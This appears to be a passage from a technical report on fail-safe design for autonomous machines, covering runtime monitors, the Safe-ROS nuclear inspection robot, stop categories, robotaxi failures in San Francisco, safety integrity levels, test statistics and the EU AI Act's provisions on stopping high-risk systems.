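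The more useful finding was that the arm violated two requirements on the test bed that it had met in simulation, although nobody had introduced a fault. The arm was supposed to pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, but its built-in safety mode enforced a shorter pull. The gripper was supposed to apply 180 newtons, its maximum force, which it could not always reach. The researchers changed the requirements to 0.2 to 0.5 metres and 100 to 180 newtons.

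In both cases the monitor worked correctly and the requirement was wrong. Unchanged, the requirements would have caused repeated alarms on a healthy robot. But relaxing a requirement because a machine cannot meet it is risky, since the original figure may have been set for a good reason. The team based the new force range on experiments, which is a reasonable defence, though the reported fault test shows only that 40 newtons is too weak.

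The arm was nearly finished when this work began. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), a later account of several projects, contrasts this project with others that used formal methods from the start. Starting late makes it tempting to write requirements that describe whatever the robot already does. But Farrell and colleagues found that the system was too novel for them to write detailed requirements without a working version to study.

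### Safe-ROS and the separate safety system

If one program both drives a robot and checks its driving, a single mistake can disable both. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) therefore gave a nuclear inspection robot a second system responsible only for safety. ROS is the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software for connecting the parts of a robot.

The main system steers the four-wheeled robot using lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It estimates the robot's position and plans a path using probabilistic methods, and the researchers do not try to prove that these always work. The safety system is a tiny program whose only rule is to stop the robot immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A third program normally passes the main system's speed commands to the motors, but when it receives a stop signal, it sends a speed of zero instead.

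The rule is small enough for a computer to check every possible behaviour of the program that contains it, a technique called model checking. The researchers verified the property

G(too_close → F stopped)

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". In words, whenever the program registers that the robot is too close to something, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also proved that the program in the middle lets only zero-speed commands through after a stop request. That proof covers a simplified model of the program and not the Python code that runs on the robot.

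"Eventually" is a weak word in a safety requirement, because a robot that hit a wall and came to rest ten minutes later would satisfy the property. The model checker could not express time limits, so the proof leaves out the word "immediately" in the original rule. A robot on a floor with the grip of dry paving, with a delay of a tenth of a second, can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is moving at less than about 0.4 metres per second.

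The property also concerns what the program has registered, which may differ from what the robot has done. In the published code, the program records "stopped" straight after sending the stop command, without measuring the robot's speed. It therefore omits the final step, confirming the result. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not account for errors in perception, delayed messages or motors that respond badly.

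They also tested the system in a simulated nuclear waste store, where the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting place. The safety system intervened so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot's path out of unsafe areas, but the safety system still had to intervene several more times. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. They have not yet done fault injection or statistical trials, so the study provides no rates of missed or false alarms for a calculation like the one above.

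The two systems are not yet fully separate. In the prototype they share a computer and a lidar sensor, so neither can detect an obstacle that the lidar misses. The finished design is meant to have separate processors and duplicate sensors. The prototype also lets the robot resume driving once the stop signals end, without a person resetting it.

Software may not be the best choice for a rule this simple, and Benjumea and colleagues concede that a hardware cut-off could do the same job. Anderson and Dennis describe one for their pond robot, in which flexible whiskers around the hull press switches that cut the power to the propellers. Engineers can estimate the reliability of such a switch with some confidence. A verified program is more useful for complicated responses that a switch cannot perform, such as guiding the robot back to a door, which the researchers plan to try next. These responses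 matter because a robot that stops beside something dangerous is not necessarily safe.

### P7009.1, the planned standard on interventions

Benjumea and colleagues describe their design as in line with IEEE 7009 and P7009.1, the project to extend that standard, but do not claim that the design conforms to either. IEEE 7009 concerns the design of fail-safe mechanisms, whereas P7009.1, subtitled "Interventions in the Event of Anomalous Behavior", concerns systems already in operation. According to IEEE, P7009.1 will define capabilities that provide a basis for intervening when such a system behaves anomalously, provided that those capabilities are an integral part of a safety management system.

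McDermid and Parsons describe a safety management system as the processes, procedures, management activities and culture that an organization uses to operate safely. Airlines and railways have had such systems for years. They usually cover policy, risk management, checks on whether the precautions work, and training. Autonomous machines require additions to all four. For example, a site might ban a robot from certain areas after finding a fault in its software, and cleaners need to be sure that someone has switched off its autonomy before they touch it. The organization must also keep recordings that investigators can replay after an accident.

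This connection makes sense because a monitor cannot detect many of the problems described above. Only an organization can find out that operators have been disabling an alarm, or that two fleets are obstructing each other. But the connection also limits who can use the standard. A nuclear site can add new capabilities to its existing safety management system, but the owner of a household robot has no such system, so the manufacturer or a service company would have to provide one.

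The working group's literature search for the extension suggests a strong interest in learning from experience. According to Wallace's guide to the evidence base, the search terms include "near miss", "close call", "root cause analysis" and "safety management system", some of them shortened. Another term, "authenti.", may relate to checking that whoever orders an intervention is entitled to do so. The list, which Wallace says may still change, has no term for overriding or stopping a machine. The group had begun collecting this literature by July 2024.

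The formal project started a little later. Minutes from the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA, 2024) show that its committee for new standards recommended approval without objections on 30 October 2024, with authorization until December 2028. Approval followed on 12 November.

IEEE's pages conflict on whether P7009.1 is still active. The project's page listed it as active in January 2026, but in June 2026 IEEE's page for IEEE 7009 listed no active projects for the same working group. The project is probably still active and the June page was probably incomplete, because no withdrawal appears in two of the places where one might be recorded. The only withdrawn project in IEEE SA's list of approvals from May 2026 is an unrelated one on electrical protection, and P7009.1 is not among the seven withdrawal requests in IEEE SA's *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (2026).

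## Shutdown and graceful degradation

P7009's planners were worried about machines that keep operating after something has gone wrong, so IEEE's 2017 authorization request called for clear criteria to "terminate unsuccessful or compromised operations in a safe and consistent manner".

A machine can terminate an operation without switching off, as when a delivery robot abandons a delivery and drives back to its depot. The request therefore did not commit the working group to switching machines off, but it presented ending the task as the natural response to a malfunction.

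The published scope of IEEE 7009 refers to "effective fail-safe mechanisms" and does not mention termination (IEEE, 2024). This is weak evidence of a change, because the 2017 scope did not mention it either. The word appeared only in the separate statement of need. The working group's later progress report, by Farrell and colleagues, is stronger evidence. It refers to mechanisms "to cope with failures", which could include slowing down or switching to a spare part. This fits the range of responses in the search terms that Wallace published. Stopping is probably one of several responses in IEEE 7009, which leaves designers to choose the one that suits their machine.

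### Ways to respond to a failure

Factory engineers have long distinguished between ways of stopping a machine. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, numbered 0 to 2. The table lists these and three responses that keep a machine working in some form.

| Response | What happens | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal of power (stop category 0) | The motors lose power at once, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically to a halt | Almost nothing, apart from any mechanical brake |
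| Controlled stop (stop category 1) | The machine slows down under control, and the motors lose power once it is still | Motors, power supply and controls |
| Stop with power kept (stop category 2) | The machine slows down under control, and the motors keep their power afterwards | The same parts, for as long as the machine stands there |
| Return to a safe place | The machine travels to a depot, an exit or a landing site | Navigation, steering and enough energy for the trip |
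| Reduced operation | The machine continues at a lower speed or with fewer functions | Enough sensors and controls for the remaining work |
| Handover | A person takes control | An alert person, the controls and, for a remote operator, the radio link |

Removing the power is the most dependable response because so little has to work for it to succeed. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), a text on protecting particle accelerators, calls the principle "de-energize-to-trip". Designers arrange the safety system so that a power cut or a broken wire has the same effect as a stop command. Railway air brakes apply the same principle using air pressure.

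Removing the power is not always the quickest or gentlest way to stop a machine. A circular saw's heavy blade may coast for half a minute after losing power. In a category 1 stop, the motor can brake the blade in a few seconds before the power goes off. A robot arm that holds a load with an electromagnet would drop it in a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the arm keeps hold of the load, but a faulty signal could then set the arm moving again. For this reason, IEC 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

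When a machine stops also matters. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action midway can create risks, and advises companies to approve a robot's "exit states" in advance. A robot lifting a pallet onto a shelf, for instance, might have two approved exits: finish placing the pallet or lower it to the floor. Gill-Lakhowal is discussing robots that stop because someone has withdrawn their permission to act, perhaps with no fault in the robot, but a half-lifted pallet is equally dangerous when a fault causes the stop.

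In extreme cases, the fail-safe response may be to destroy the machine, as launch sites do with rockets that veer towards populated areas. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) allows for this where destruction would minimise the damage. It also contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner, which is safe as soon as someone switches it off, with a moving driverless vehicle, which may have to slow down gradually and warn the traffic around it.

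Handover differs from the other responses because it takes an unpredictable amount of time. A group at the 2024 workshop described by Farrell and colleagues scored its case studies partly on how quickly a person would have to take over if the system asked, and the scores ranged from 1 or 2 for some systems to 5 for others. If a driver who has been reading needs ten seconds to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel, a car moving at 108 kilometres per hour travels 300 metres in that time. The car has to drive that distance safely without help, and it needs another response ready in case the driver has fallen asleep.

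### Continuing with less

Graceful degradation means continuing with reduced functions or performance after a failure. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23 (2017), an international working group on weaknesses in programming languages, treats it as a synonym for "fail soft" and says telephone exchanges and online shops typically use it. Dropping one call in a hundred is a nuisance, but shutting down the exchange may prevent people from calling an ambulance.

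The delivery robot can use the same approach on ice. If it slows from 1.5 to 0.8 metres per second, its stopping distance is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8² / (2 × 0.1 × 9.8) ≈ 0.49 metres

which is the same as on a dry day. The robot can finish its delivery with its usual safety margin. However, a one-kilometre trip now takes 21 minutes instead of 11, so the robot spends nearly twice as long among pedestrians who are also slipping. The calculation also assumes that the robot has recognised the ice and estimated the grip correctly.

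Degradation and shutdown often work in sequence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, explains that duplicate or differently designed parts can keep a protective function available after one of them fails. Fail-safe logic then determines what happens when that protection can no longer be guaranteed, typically by withdrawing the permit the hazardous operation needs to run.

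This gives designers a workable rule for when to move from degraded operation to shutdown. A delivery robot with two brake sensors might slow down when it loses one, because the other still protects pedestrians, and stop when it loses both. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* similarly divides detected failures by severity, with mild ones leading to an alert and dangerous ones bringing the system to a safe state. Mild failures also need a deadline, because a company with many deliveries to make has an incentive to let a slowed robot run for weeks on its last brake sensor.

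### The minimal risk condition

The car industry calls the end point of a fail-safe response a *minimal risk condition*. Standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a driver or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Driving the vehicle to that condition is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. If an automated car relies on its driver to take over, the driver may have to carry out this manoeuvre. A robotaxi has no driver, so its software must do it.

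A vehicle must be stopped to be in a minimal risk condition. Driving slowly to a garage therefore doesn't qualify, though it may be a good way to reach one. A stop on the hard shoulder or in the middle lane could qualify, because "minimal" means that the risk is lower than if the trip continued, even if considerable risk remains.

The definition is also about crashes. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman and William Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped to avoid a crash and then blocked fire engines. City emergency services reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these cases harmed a person. But a three-minute delay to a fire engine can lead to more deaths than a minor collision, and a vehicle designed only to minimise its own risk of crashing will not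 account for that.

Koopman and Widen also want safety definitions to cover a vehicle suddenly forced out of its operational design domain, for example by fog. If a car stops on a motorway because its cameras cannot see through a fog bank, the drivers behind may not see the car.

### Where stopping is dangerous

The rule "when in doubt, stop" works for machines that are safe when stopped, such as trains, but fails for those that must keep operating to stay safe. It is easy to program and test, and bystanders know what to expect.

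An aircraft in flight is an exception because it has to land at a suitable airport before it can stop safely, and that requires most of its systems to keep working. An airliner that loses all its engines can glide, but it has to land within about half an hour, whether or not there is a runway nearby. Crewed spacecraft have the same problem for longer. NASA requires them to be able to run, without help from Earth, any function whose loss would be catastrophic, so that a broken radio link does not also leave the crew without air.

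Some parts of an aircraft can still be shut down safely. Pilots switch off a burning engine because the remaining ones can keep the aircraft flying. An autopilot is harder to shut down safely. In 2009, Air France flight 447 was in level flight over the Atlantic when ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot switched itself off, leaving the two pilots in the cockpit to fly by hand. They did not understand what had happened, and one of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost their lift. Less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

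The autopilot had followed a version of the rule by disengaging when its speed readings became unreliable. That was defensible for the autopilot as a component, but at the level of the whole aircraft, it handed control, at night and without warning, to pilots who had the same bad readings. A designer who writes "the system disengages" in a safety plan still has to specify who or what will take control immediately afterward.

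#### The mine drone

*Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) describes an inspection drone for underground mines that has no pilot on board to take over. A person flies it by remote control through newly blasted side tunnels, where rocks may still fall and people cannot safely go.

The team chose to have the drone return home if it loses its radio signal, rather than land on the spot. The uneven floor could damage the drone during landing, and its lithium battery could then overheat and ignite methane or coal dust. Even if the drone landed safely, nobody should enter the tunnel to collect it.

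In its simple first method, the software records every command from the pilot and replays them in reverse once the signal is lost. This wastes time because the drone flies in and out of each side tunnel again, but it keeps the drone on a path that was free of obstacles on the way in.

Ryan and colleagues name two weaknesses in this method, new obstacles and drift. Dust in the rotors, air currents and sensor errors all push the drone off course. Suppose a steady draught pushes the drone left at one centimetre per second on the way out, and the pilot corrects for it by steering right at the same speed. In reverse, the correction pushes the drone left and the draught still blows left, so the drone drifts at two centimetres per second, or six metres over a five-minute return. The main corridor is about ten metres wide, so a drone that started in the middle would hit the wall.

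Battery life is another limit, because flights last at most about 15 minutes. If the return takes as long as the outward flight, a drone that loses contact after eight minutes will run out of power before it gets home.

The team's safety analysis added further responses for such cases. The drone should detect obstacles and steer around them. If it is unsure of its status, it should hover. If it cannot calculate a route home, it should fly to the nearest reflective marker on the main corridor's roof and hover there. It should land, which is its nearest equivalent to a full stop, only if contact has not returned by the end of its maximum operating time.

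This plan is more complicated than cutting the power, so more can go wrong. In early simulations, the drone did not reverse its commands at all because of a logical error in the model of its software. It also drifted enough in the simulations that the team concluded it needed to work out its position from markers and other landmarks. That is hard with a fixed forward-facing camera because the tunnel looks different on the way back. The team could not test the drone extensively in a working mine, so its safety there is still unproven.

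The same machine may also need to respond differently to different failures. Farrell and colleagues mention a French Army challenge in which robots might stop and warn their operator when they cannot find a way forward, but turn back by themselves when they lose contact. The robot's software has to identify the failure correctly before it can select the right response.

### Two robotaxi failures in San Francisco

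On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres underneath it.

The robotaxi had already come to a stable stop, but then it moved again. When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month, it explained that the software had classified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to clear the lane. That response is sensible after a scraped door, because a car standing in traffic may cause a second crash, but it was dangerous with a person under the car.

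Koopman and Widen write that the company tried to present the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. They are not persuaded, because the software had lost track of a pedestrian the vehicle had just hit, and the vehicle moved off before the software had established where she was. A designer can recognize that a person who disappears from the sensors after an impact may be under the vehicle, even without foreseeing this unusual sequence of two collisions.

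On these facts, "when in doubt, stop" was the right rule, and the software should have applied it for longer. Requiring an external reset before the car could move again would have prevented the dragging. This requirement has drawbacks, for instance if a car stops on a railway crossing, but a remote operator with a working camera view could often deal with those cases.

The second failure happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

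Waymo said that its cars treat a junction with a dark traffic light as one where everyone must stop and take turns, but that they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. Too many cars asked for confirmation at the same time, and the staff fell behind.

This can happen quickly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 operators each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, 10 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. During a power cut, 60 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are stopped in the road, and the last of them faces a five-minute wait. The handover fails even though each car is behaving as designed, because the power cut affects the whole fleet at once.

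In December 2025, a substation fire led to a mass stranding of vehicles. Koopman and Widen had warned of this kind of failure in 2024. They described an earlier mass stranding that people attributed to a concert, which had overloaded the mobile phone network in another part of the city, and asked what would happen if a disaster cut communications or the power to traffic lights.

Stopping was reasonable for any single car that was unsure about a junction, but for a fleet it would have been better to ask for human checks less often, or to wait at the kerb instead of in the junction. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars specific information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the queues, but it also removes some human checks and helps only with the kind of outage the company now expects.

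### Comparing the expected harm

The Cruise case favours staying put but the power cut favours moving on, so designers need a way to compare the responses in a given situation. For each response, they can multiply the probability of each harmful outcome by its severity and add up the results.

Suppose a robotaxi on a busy dual carriageway registers a bump, loses a sensor and stops in its lane. Help will take 15 minutes to arrive. The car can stay in the lane, pull over to the hard shoulder or drive slowly to an exit two kilometres away. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and we assume that a crash seriously injures one person on average.

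- **Staying in the lane:** Another vehicle hits the car with a probability of 0.2 percent per minute. Over 15 minutes this comes to about 3 percent.
- **Pulling over:** The manoeuvre causes a crash with a probability of 0.4 percent. On the shoulder the risk is 0.02 percent per minute, or 0.3 percent over 15 minutes. The total is 0.7 percent.
- **Driving to the exit:** At 40 kilometres per hour the trip takes three minutes. With a missing sensor and faster traffic behind, the risk is 0.3 percent per minute, or 0.9 percent in all. The car is then off the road, and the example ignores any later risk.

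Pulling over is the best choice, and staying in the lane is more than four times as dangerous. The next table shows the expected serious injuries per 1,000 such events when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Stay in lane | Pull over | Drive to exit | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 7 | 9 | Pull over |
| The exit is one kilometre away | 30 | 7 | 4.5 | Drive to exit |
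| Traffic is so light that the risk in the lane is a tenth as high | 3 | 7 | 9 | Stay in lane |
| There is a 5 percent chance that a person is under the car | 30 | 57 | 59 | Stay in lane |

The last row reverses the original ranking of staying and moving. If driving off with someone under the car always causes one more serious injury, a 5 percent chance that someone is there adds 50 injuries per 1,000 events to both responses that move the car, and none to staying. The two choices are equal when the chance is 2.3 percent, the difference between 3 and 0.7 percent. The car should therefore stay where it is even when the software estimates a 97 percent chance that nobody is under it.

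A car cannot easily estimate such a small probability just after a crash, particularly with a broken sensor. Cruise's software did not consider the possibility once it had misclassified the impact. Designers can do this part of the calculation in advance and turn it into a fixed rule: after any impact that might have involved a person, the car stays still until somebody has looked underneath. The rule will sometimes leave a car stopped in fast traffic after it hits a plastic crate, but with these numbers that risk is worth accepting.

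The calculation also assumes that only one car is in trouble. If a power cut stops 50 robotaxis on the same road, each may do little harm alone, but together they may block every lane to an ambulance. A fleet operator would have to add this combined harm to the first column, and the harm grows with the number of cars already stopped.

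## Testing, certification and use of the standard

A robot programmed with the right response to a failure may still not carry it out, so P7009's planners wanted a way to measure how safely a system fails. Under the scope in IEEE's 2017 authorization request, the standard would include procedures for "measuring, testing, and certifying" this ability on a scale from weak to strong, along with instructions for improving systems that performed badly.

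The scope of the published standard, as given in IEEE's record, omits that sentence but keeps the sentences on either side of it word for word. According to the record, the standard provides a baseline of methods and tools, but the record does not mention measuring or certifying the result.

### The missing scale

Some catalogues still print the old wording. In April 2026, StandICT.eu, an EU-funded catalogue of standards, showed IEEE's 2017 scope under the project number P7009 and the topic "Web 4.0 and virtual worlds". The AI Standards Hub (2024), a British catalogue, gives the correct publication date but the old scope, with an IEEE copyright notice from 2022, which suggests that the old scope was still in IEEE's description five years into the project. A buyer who relies on either catalogue might ask a supplier for a rating that the standard may not offer.

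A scope is only a summary, so the body of the standard could still contain a scale, though the public evidence mildly suggests that it does not. None of the index terms in IEEE's record refers to a rating, level or scale, and Wallace's *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base* describes a requirement-based framework without mentioning grades. But the index terms are patchy, and Wallace's guide is mainly about the literature behind the standard, so only the full text can confirm whether there is a scale. None of these documents gives a reason for the change.

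P7001, another project in the 7000 series, had the similar aim of defining "measurable, testable levels of transparency", according to the table of standards in Fisher and colleagues. The published standard, IEEE 7001, has levels from 0 to 5, defined separately for groups such as users and accident investigators. An inspector can often assign a level by checking for a feature, such as a recorder that stores the robot's decisions. Fail-safety is harder to grade because it depends on how a machine behaves in rare events.

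### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, grades these functions by how rarely they fail. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. A safety function is a single protective action, such as stopping the delivery robot when its two brake sensors disagree, and a SIL applies to that function rather than to the whole robot.

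For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the standard uses the average probability that it fails when needed, and for one that acts more often or continuously, the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table gives the bands for both measures and the amount of failure-free testing that would support a claim to be within each band.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Trials without failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure |
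|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The delivery robot's brake sensor fails once in 10,000 hours, or about once in 2.7 years at ten hours a day, so the figures for rarely used functions apply. A check that catches 99 percent of those failures misses 1 in 100, which puts the check in SIL 1, just short of SIL 2.

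The same robot might have a SIL 3 function that disconnects an overheating battery and nothing to protect it on icy kerbs. A single grade from weak to strong would have to combine the two. An average would hide the problem with ice. Using the lowest grade would avoid this but would rate almost every outdoor robot "weak", because there is nearly always some failure nobody has prepared for.

A workshop group described by Farrell and colleagues scored case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics and plotted each characteristic separately on a radar chart. The group warned that its numbers were ratings and not a numerical scale. A system rated 4 for risk is not twice as risky as one rated 2, so an average of such scores has no clear meaning.

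The probability bands suit parts that break at random. Software mistakes are not random in this sense, and IEC 61508 deals with them mainly by recommending methods for developing and checking software, which become stricter at higher levels. A SIL for software is therefore largely a judgement about how people developed it. The P7009 working group included IEC 61508 in its literature list, *7009X EB*, but this does not show that it influenced the text of IEEE 7009.

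*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews systems that run part of their control software in a data centre and need a local controller to take over if the connection fails. IEC 61508 and its automotive version, ISO 26262, set safety integrity levels for such a controller, but neither was written with cloud control in mind. According to the review, nobody has yet worked out how evidence about fallbacks and software updates should count towards these levels, or how to certify the handover of control from the cloud to the machine.

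### How many trials are enough

Farrell and colleagues ask how many tests are enough for an autonomous system, and leave the question open. For one simple case, statistics provides an answer. Suppose that a robot's emergency stop fails with probability p each time, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually want 95 percent confidence, so they look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

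(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the probability of failure is therefore about 1 in 1,000. The trials cannot show whether the true probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

At ten minutes each, 3,000 trials take 500 hours, which is practical for a company planning to sell thousands of robots. For the continuous functions in the table, a fleet of 1,000 robots, each working ten hours a day, would have to run for 30 days without a dangerous failure to support a claim of SIL 1, a little over eight years for SIL 3 and 82 years for SIL 4. Manufacturers therefore have to support claims at the higher levels with other evidence, such as failure data for individual parts.

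The test also rejects many robots that meet the target of 1 failure in 1,000 attempts. A robot whose stop fails once in 3,000 attempts is three times better than the target, but it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a robot would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 58,000. Manufacturers will therefore be tempted to repeat the test after a failure.

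Repeating a test until a run has no failures undermines the result. A robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Over 20 such runs, the chance that at least one is clean rises to 64 percent, and a manufacturer could report only that run. An honest manufacturer counts all the trials. With one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so it takes about 4,700 trials to support the same claim of a rate below 1 in 1,000. A buyer should therefore ask when the manufacturer decided how many trials to run, and what happened to any earlier ones.

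Testing a fail-safe is also difficult because something must fail first. In the fleet of 1,000 robots, a brake sensor fails naturally about once a day, so observing 3,000 real failures would take about eight years. Engineers instead introduce faults deliberately, for instance by freezing the sensor's signal. This makes the trials practical, but the results apply only to the faults the engineers thought of. Corrosion might make a real sensor drift slowly before it freezes, and a check that reliably detects a frozen signal might miss the drift.

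### Why changing conditions break the rule

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble future use. Suppose the robot completes its 3,000 trials in summer, with no ice and no failures. In winter, one stop in ten is on ice, and one in five of those leaves the robot in the road. The overall failure rate is then 2 percent, 20 times the upper bound that the rule correctly gave for summer conditions.

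A company could add trials on ice, but it would first have to think of ice and then decide how much of the testing to do on it. These decisions are manageable for an operational design domain such as a warehouse, but on a public pavement the mix of surfaces, weather and people varies between streets and over the years. Farrell and colleagues point out that developers usually measure a system's performance on the same data they used to build and check it, with no guarantee that the data represents the places where the system will work.

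The trials must also be independent. Suppose the company runs 100 trials on each of 30 streets, and whether the robot stops depends entirely on the street. The 99 repeats on each street then add no information, so the company has 30 independent trials, not 3,000, and the upper bound is about 10 percent. This problem is common with software because it tends to repeat the same mistake in the same situation.

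Simulation makes it easy to run a million trials on thousands of imaginary streets. The rule then gives an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator. That bound applies to the real robot only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. The robotic arm for catching space debris, for example, violated two requirements on the test bed that it had met in simulation.

Finally, the rule assumes that the system stays the same. A retrained model may make new mistakes, including on tasks the previous version handled well, so under the strictest reading, the count restarts at zero after each update. A company that runs 100 trials a day needs 30 days to complete 3,000, so if it updates its software every month, each version will finish its tests just as the next one replaces it.

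Keeping the safety function separate from the software that changes can reduce this burden. The nuclear inspection robot in the Safe-ROS study has a small safety program with a fixed rule, and retraining the navigation software would not change that program. The program's old test results would still be useful, but only if the new navigation software kept the robot within the conditions tested. At 0.4 metres per second, the robot can stop within the required 5 centimetres. If retraining led it to drive at 0.6 metres per second, it would need about 9 centimetres to stop, and the unchanged safety program would act too late.

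Farrell and colleagues recommend designing systems so that engineers can verify parts separately and repeat only the checks that a change affects. They also describe a project that used mathematical verification, simulated tests and physical experiments to study the robot that hands table legs to a person. The researchers used the results of each method to improve the models or requirements for the others. Combining the methods probably finds more mistakes than using any one alone, but there is no agreed way to turn the combined results into a single measure of confidence.

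The workshop's research roadmap therefore lists standard scoring rubrics and templates for safety evidence among the things researchers should produce within the next ten years. It puts broad acceptance by regulators more than 20 years away. These are the participants' aspirations, not forecasts, but they show that two years after IEEE published the standard, specialists still thought a common scoring method had to be developed.

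### Certification

IEEE has a certification programme for AI, but it does not appear to cover fail-safety. The IEEE Standards Association's page *IEEE CertifAIEd*, updated in September 2026, describes an ethical framework with four areas: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor looking at accountability might ask who is responsible for a delivery robot's brakes without testing them, so the robot could do well in all four areas and still slide off an icy kerb.

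The menu of certification programmes on the same site also includes online age verification and the cybersecurity of medical devices, but it has no entry for IEEE 7009. A manufacturer can still declare that its product conforms to the standard and pay an outside inspector to check that claim. The inspection's value depends on whether the standard's requirements are precise enough for two inspectors to reach the same conclusion.

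### European law

The European Union's AI Act contains two provisions close to the subject of IEEE 7009. Both concern systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and that the system "come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). A button that only cuts the power would not be enough for a drone.

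Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The European Commission's *Article 15* says developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A developer who can achieve this resilience in some other way therefore doesn't need a fail-safe plan.

Recital 75 of the Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies occur or when it goes outside predetermined boundaries, according to the copy in law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide, *Recital 75*. These two triggers resemble a runtime monitor's alarm and a system leaving its operational design domain. The recital mentions only interruption, whereas IEEE 7009 probably also covers continuing with reduced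 functions.

These quotations come from the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended it. Developers can check the exact current wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the additions and deletions. The Omnibus also amended EU regulations on machinery and civil aviation, which may matter more than the AI Act to makers of delivery robots and drones.

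Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards meant to support them were late.

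Those standards have a legal status that IEEE 7009 lacks. If a high-risk system conforms to a *harmonised standard*, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write such standards for the AI Act. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. IEEE 7009 could gain the same status only if a European body adopted its text. Until then, a company can use IEEE 7009 to help explain its design to a regulator, but must still show that the design meets the law.

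The Act's passages on stopping and fail-safe plans do not cite IEEE 7009, which was published three weeks after the Act's date of 13 June 2024. A later reference is more likely to appear in guidance. For example, the *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has separate sections on backup plans and on systems that continue to learn. It is still unclear whether that guideline or any other official text cites IEEE 7009. The standard's entry in the EU-funded StandICT.eu catalogue is not a legal endorsement.

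### Industry and procurement

It is also unknown how many companies use IEEE 7009 or whether public buyers ask for it. Evidence could appear in tender documents, supply contracts, product manuals and the safety arguments that manufacturers give to regulators, but many of these are confidential. A company can also download the standard for free and follow it without telling anyone, so a thorough search that found nothing would not prove that nobody uses it.

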